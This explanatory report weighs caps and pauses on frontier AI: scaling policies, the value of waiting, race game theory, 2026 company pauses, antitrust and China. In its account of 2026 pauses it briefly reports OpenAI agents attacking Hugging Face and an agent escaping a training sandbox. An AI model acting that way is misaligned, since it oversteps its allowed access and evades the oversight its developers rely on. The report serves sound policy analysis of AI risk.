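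Paul Christiano, another supporter, thought that without better protective measures, the question was "when rather than if" development should pause. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold and so provide most of the benefit of a pause. He also accepted that people could reasonably say it is not responsible for private companies to cause a 1% risk of extinction.

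Holden Karnofsky would have paused AI development at once if everyone had shared his views. In *We're not ready* (2023), he describes a pause that ends when it is clear how to advance a little with negligible catastrophic risk, then begins again before the next dangerous step, in a sequence that might take decades. This is a cap with bounded steps and a very strict standard, and in practice it would halt development most of the time. He still backed scaling policies as a compromise, because people who think the danger is remote can support a conditional pause.

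Campos's *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) criticizes Anthropic for setting its thresholds by what a model can do rather than by how much risk it creates. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a Level 3 model could survive on its own in the real world, without indicating whether that meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. By contrast, US nuclear regulators require reactor designs to have a theoretical chance of core damage no higher than 1 in 10,000 a year, and the best plants in operation achieve about 1 in a million.

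Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely a Level 3 system was to cause human extinction, and several gave figures above 1% a year. This informal poll is weak evidence of the true risk, but his main point doesn't depend on it. He holds that a developer has failed if it can't show that its risk is acceptably low, even if no one has shown that the risk is high. No frontier developer could have met that standard in 2023, so a cap based on it would have been a halt from the first day.

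Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was whether enacting them would make stronger regulation easier or harder. He expected many more opportunities to tighten the rules as AI grew in economic importance, while Campos expected too little time for that. In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defender of the institute's 2023 call for a pause objected to presuming that a pause would be temporary. Another reader concluded in early 2025 that Hubinger's title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies that governments enforce internationally.

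### What an extra year of waiting is worth

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith also favours the structure of a scaling policy over a single pause. He uses "red-lighting" for stopping dangerous development and "greenlighting" for approving the next stage once it is safe enough. A regime with only red lights would be simpler, and he thinks it could be worth having if the danger were extreme. But he doubts governments could sustain one for decades, because too many groups could build AI unsafely, political leaders change, and research on algorithms is hard to police.

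He also warns against demanding something like a formal proof or near-total consensus before lifting a restriction, because waiting carries its own risks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove these risks, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

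Suppose the risk from building superintelligence today is 10%, and each year of safety work removes 30% of the risk that remains. The rule for ending the wait then makes a large difference:

| When the wait ends | Years of waiting | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another year would lower the risk by less than 0.75 points | 4 | 2.4% |
| Another year would lower the risk by less than 0.1 points | 10 | 0.3% |
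| The risk is below one in a million | 33 | 0.00008% |

With these invented figures, a fixed standard of one in a million turns the cap into a halt lasting a generation. Weighing costs and benefits instead ends the wait much sooner, but at a level of risk that no nuclear regulator would tolerate. The shortest wait results from considering only the interests of people alive today. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, and giving them weight favours a longer wait.

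He concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably hold back superintelligence for at least several years. That conclusion could change if waiting became more dangerous, for instance because existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He distinguishes the slower pace he wants from a halt to model training.

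Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are advanced enough to make extra time useful. He therefore believes that the level assurance methods can certify would hardly have risen during a halt in 2023 but would rise during a slowdown now.

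Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. Experiments by Burns and colleagues that year, in which GPT-4 learned from a much weaker model, somewhat support his view. Whether he is right matters because a halt at the frontier can end safely only if the level of capability that assurance methods can certify rises during the halt.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Such a pause would largely remove the worry about authoritarian states. Amodei's remaining reasons against pausing would be the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can build it safely.

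Amodei's proposal could also produce the halt he rejects. If no developer could meet his capability standards for the next level, the authorities could stop all training at that level, and the frontier would stay where it was until one could. Whether his law meant a slowdown or a halt would depend on how strict an agency made the standards and how quickly researchers learned to meet them.

### What developers could still do under a frontier halt

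A halt at the frontier would stop developers from building more capable general models, but most present uses of AI could continue. Rodriguez points out that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now, while businesses found new uses for them. Companies could compete on price, reliability and products for particular trades. But better tools and harnesses would keep making existing models more capable, so a halt on training alone would not hold capability constant.

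Developers could also build narrow systems. Under the pause Karnofsky imagined in *We're not ready*, people would keep making models harder to jailbreak and improving AI for specific purposes such as search, but they would try to avoid breakthroughs that improved general ability. He admits that this line is hard to draw and that a policy could not draw it perfectly.

Safety research would be the most important permitted activity. Carlsmith sees alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, as the main purpose of restraint. Some advocates of a halt would ban even this research, because it might also lead to more capable systems. A would then have few ways to rise, and the halt would have no obvious end. Some would use the time to enhance human abilities instead, but Carlsmith notes that even enhanced researchers might eventually have to work on real AI systems.

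The design of the halt also affects what happens when it ends. Karnofsky feared that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a temporary ban on large training runs. Once the ban ended, developers could use several years of accumulated gains at once, and progress might be far faster than if nobody had paused. Raising the limit in bounded steps would reduce this danger if regulators could still enforce the steps despite pressure from companies with idle computers.

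### The charge that the cap stops nothing

The opposite objection is that a cap set by developers has no effect. Rodriguez observes that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. If a company waits to see what its new model can do before deciding what level of capability it can certify, it will never find that the model exceeds that level.

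In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos identified a more specific loophole, which he called the "white knight clause". It lets a company exceed its limit if it believes that less careful competitors would otherwise get ahead. Every leading developer thinks of itself as one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause.

The second version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a dangerous threshold. The first version contained only a weaker form of this exception, and stated that other companies' dangerous models would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. A later comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* traces this change and quotes Karnofsky as saying that such policies were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did.

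OpenAI's November proposal is open to the same objection, because it names no enforcer and, as InfoCom notes, outsiders can't check the company's perplexity figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed work in 2026, so the charge goes too far if it means that voluntary limits never delay anything. A published limit also gives outsiders something definite to criticise, which Christiano considered one of the main benefits of scaling policies. Hubinger hoped for a larger effect, arguing that governments are very good at dealing with the last 20% of companies once the other 80% have committed to a standard. But by early 2025, one reader of his post saw no likely way for 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in the time available.

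Supporters often reply that a weak first version can grow stricter. Campos asked for evidence that this had happened within five years in any industry. The example he could think of was aviation, where it took decades and many crashes. A quicker way to judge a first version is to ask the developer, before training begins, which result would stop the run, since the cap limits nothing if the developer can't name one.

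## Whether a cap can hold under competition

A developer may know in advance which result should stop a training run and still continue the run, because it expects a rival to train a similar model anyway. Whether a cap holds depends on what each developer would gain by breaking it and how much it can find out about the other developers.

### Two versions of the same game

Suppose that developers A and B each decide once whether to keep to a cap or race past it. The numbers show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B. In the first version, getting ahead is worth more to a developer than the safety it gives up:

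| | B keeps to the cap | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to the cap, A gets 3 by keeping to it too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by keeping to the cap and 1 by racing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 though each would have had 3 if both had kept to the cap.

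In the second version, each developer thinks a race could end in a system that nobody controls, so getting ahead is worth less:

| | B keeps to the cap | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best to keep to the cap if B does, and to race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

A conditional cap is a limit that a developer accepts only if its competitors accept it too. In the stag hunt, a conditional pledge is enough. Once each developer believes the other's promise, neither gains by breaking its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would like B to believe the promise so that A can race and collect 4. Only a penalty changes that. If inspectors catch a breach with probability q and the penalty costs F points, keeping to the cap is the better choice when

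q × F > 1.

If they catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to cost more than 2 points.

Real developers decide repeatedly, so the threat to resume racing acts as a penalty for cheating. If the numbers in the first table are monthly payoffs, a developer that keeps to the cap earns 36 over a year. One that cheats for k months before its rival notices and starts racing earns 4k + (12 − k), which is more than 36 only if k is above 8. Quick detection can therefore sustain a conditional pledge even in the prisoner's dilemma, unless a lead of a few months settles the contest before the rival can retaliate.

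Even in the stag hunt, where every developer wants the cap, it can fail just because developers cannot see what the others are doing. Each has to be fairly sure that the others will comply. If B keeps to the cap with probability p, A expects a payoff of 4p from keeping to it and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so A does better by keeping to it only if p is above one half. If being the only cautious developer were worth −4 instead of 0, p would have to be above five-sixths. With seven rivals, each independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is only 48%.

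OpenAI says it favours limits but can't see whether others keep to comparable standards, a position much like that of a player in the stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, since it gains when its rivals hold back.

### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how much caution such a race leaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

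1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the one with the highest capability minus s wins.
4. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

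If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

s = μ / (n × e),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e.

The second formula follows from the runner-up's choice. It can win only by setting its safety level below s − Δ. If it loses, it can expect (1 − e) × s. The leader can add precautions until s − Δ equals (1 − e) × s, but any further caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake the leader.

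With μ and e both set to 1, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this model, adding teams raises the risk, partly because it narrows the gap between the best two teams. Risk also rises when teams know about capabilities, which surprised the researchers. Enmity between teams also matters a great deal. If the level of enmity, e, falls to 0.5, two teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities take full precautions, and the risk is zero.

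The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that safety always slows teams down, and that teams can neither make agreements nor check each other's precautions. These assumptions leave out much that matters for a cap, so the percentages are not forecasts. But teams in the model are less careful when they know each other's capabilities, which is relevant to OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures. Rivals can use those figures to judge how capable its AI systems are. Inspectors who report on safeguards would give developers a different kind of information, which they need for a conditional pledge.

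### What developers have done on their own

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to stop training or deploying a model if the safeguards for its level weren't ready. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is a rational response in either game when the rival is racing, because a developer that is cautious alone always gets the worst result. The new policy also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when developers in the Oxford model are already least cautious.

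OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but it could still weaken them most of the way to the rival's level. OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions.

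In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for others to do the same. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also put its largest planned run on hold. In September, it paused training and evaluation after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

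Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the release of its next model by at least six weeks, although there had been no incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

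Anthropic delayed its next model, but its competitors kept releasing theirs. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three new Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba on the 16th, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI on the 17th. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) presents one of its models, Carbon, as its most powerful for long projects. It also describes a preview feature that sets a team of agents to work from a single prompt. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Anthropic announced its delay.

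These releases don't yet show how far the delay will set Anthropic back, because the rivals had trained their models before November and Anthropic had released its own Fable 5.2 on the 9th. The disadvantage will appear only when Anthropic's next generation arrives late. Investors seemed unworried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that shareholders always punish restraint.

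Amodei's theory is that restraint can spread through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of the game, recruitment makes keeping to the cap worth more. Amodei admits that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi likes the mechanism but thinks it is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practice.

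Companies a few months apart have held back more than the Oxford model would predict, but the record doesn't show that a company would hold back for a year while others overtook it. OpenAI's pauses were responses to its own failures, and it released a new flagship model in November.

### Attempts to act together

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Constantin counts among the earlier calls that OpenAI's November proposal builds on. The signatures didn't bind the companies, but they showed each company's leaders that employees at rival companies shared their own staff's concern.

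Amodei adopted the phrase in September for a three-step plan. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, and OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators. Altman also urged countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI when he addressed the UN Security Council that month.

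On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but sets no level of capability at which companies must stop. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

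Trump has refused to go further. InfoCom reports that he cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules and warns that strict regulation could slow American progress. Congress may be more willing. The Straits Times reports that the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections and that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

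China has agreed to talk with the United States about AI, but neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei applauded the channel, which could carry the kind of warnings a joint cap would need.

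The November proposals have so far produced discussion but no agreement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and says OpenAI will probably find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. Terry (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

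### What a conditional cap needs

Developers must first agree on how to measure capability, so that each can tell whether another has exceeded the cap. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, but its rivals have not accepted it, and it has the weaknesses described earlier.

They also need inspection, which determines q in the penalty formula. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Evaluators inside a company can see training plans, internal test results and what staff do with unreleased models, none of which appears in published reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit evaluators, though thezvi finds that concern for trade secrets has kept both from giving the full access they promised. A conditional cap also requires more of evaluators than a safety review does, because those inside Anthropic would have to tell OpenAI enough to reassure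 it without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. A short statement in an agreed form, such as "no run has passed the limit this quarter", might be enough if both companies trusted the evaluators who signed it.

Evaluators can inspect only the facilities they know about. Checks on chips and data centres are meant to find undeclared ones, because a frontier training run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors register and monitor every large cluster, but no government has set up such a system. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in the US Congress in 2025, is a smaller step that would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Knowing where chips are doesn't show whether they are training a new model or running an old one.

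The agreement then has to define a trigger, the event that releases the others from their promise. A hair trigger would destroy the cap by accident. Suppose evaluators check five companies every quarter and wrongly report a breach 2% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

An accusation should lead to an inquiry before any developer is free to race. If the inquiry confirms a breach, the other developers could exceed the cap by a limited amount instead of abandoning it. OpenAI's 2025 exception is the closest thing to a trigger in use, but it applies only to a release, so a rival could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without setting it off. OpenAI's November proposals contain no trigger.

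There are few penalties beyond bad publicity and the loss of staff. If a company stands to gain $10 billion by exceeding the cap and has a 50% chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. Few regulators can impose fines that large, so an order to stop the run or withdraw the model is more plausible. Amodei's proposed law would give the authorities that power. His proposal would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. That penalty wouldn't depend on an inspector.

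The last requirement is that competition law permits the cap. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among the main developers to withhold better products looks a lot like one. A concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

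Antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, and it allows several companies to ask Congress together for a law that slows them all. They can usually write technical safety standards together too. They risk violating antitrust law if they promise each other not to build more capable systems. Amodei admits that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A cap imposed by law would need no exemption, because the companies would be obeying a regulator rather than an agreement among themselves.

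### Whether a cap protects the leading companies

Hanley and Rao's suspicion is part of a wider objection that leading companies have an interest in limiting competition while they are ahead. Karpf accepts that a race driven by profit produces bad outcomes and that regulation can change it, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of an enormous market.

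A cap holds back only the developers who have reached it, so newcomers can catch up with the leaders but can't overtake them in capability. When every company sells models of about equal ability, customers will tend to choose the best-known name, the lowest price or the most convenient software, and established companies have an advantage in each. Assurance is also a heavier burden for small developers, because a safety case costs about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

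These are good reasons to keep the leading companies from writing the rules, but weaker reasons to have no cap, because the danger from an unassured model doesn't depend on the motives of the people who warn about it. A public body could set the limit, exempt developers far below it and pay for some of the testing. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Under his five principles, the authorities would make the decision, though Congress would still have to keep company lobbyists from drafting the details.

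### Whether a cap gives the lead to China

The other main objection is that an American cap would let Chinese developers get ahead, after which the cap would bind nobody. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the US lead. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's average of about seven months and adds roughly two more months because US companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

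Part of China's progress comes from following closely behind. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. By past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead by about half.

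The same figures suggest that a modest slowdown would shorten the US lead less than many people expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. If US companies gave up half their computing power for training, the lead it gives them would fall from 13 months to about 10. They would have to give up three-quarters to halve that lead. This estimate is rough because it assumes that China's chip supply stays the same and that the past relationship between computing power and capability continues.

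A delay in release, by contrast, may hardly change the real gap between American and Chinese developers. If American companies keep each new model to themselves for six more months, Chinese developers have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, and that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. But it notes that a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so the conclusion doesn't fully apply to a cap on training.

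Export controls could add to the lead. Amodei wants the government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres abroad, and act against distillation. thezvi names three bills he is asking Congress to pass, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. He thinks the American lead is even safer than Amodei does. Controls also give China less reason to accept a joint limit from a country that is trying to keep it behind, though China may have more reason to accept one if the alternative is falling further behind.

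Anthropic and OpenAI say they have made distillation much harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence is that new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Coding agents are especially vulnerable to distillation because users can see each action an agent takes even when its reasoning is hidden. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. China could close the gap fastest in coding, since it is also the skill that most helps AI developers build better AI.

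All these replies support a temporary or partial slowdown. If the assured level instead stayed at today's frontier and US companies stopped there, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven to nine months at their present pace, or in a little over a year if they could no longer learn from American models. The United States could therefore hold a strict cap alone for perhaps a year. To keep one for longer, it would need either a Chinese commitment that inspectors could check or better assurance methods that allowed the limit to rise.
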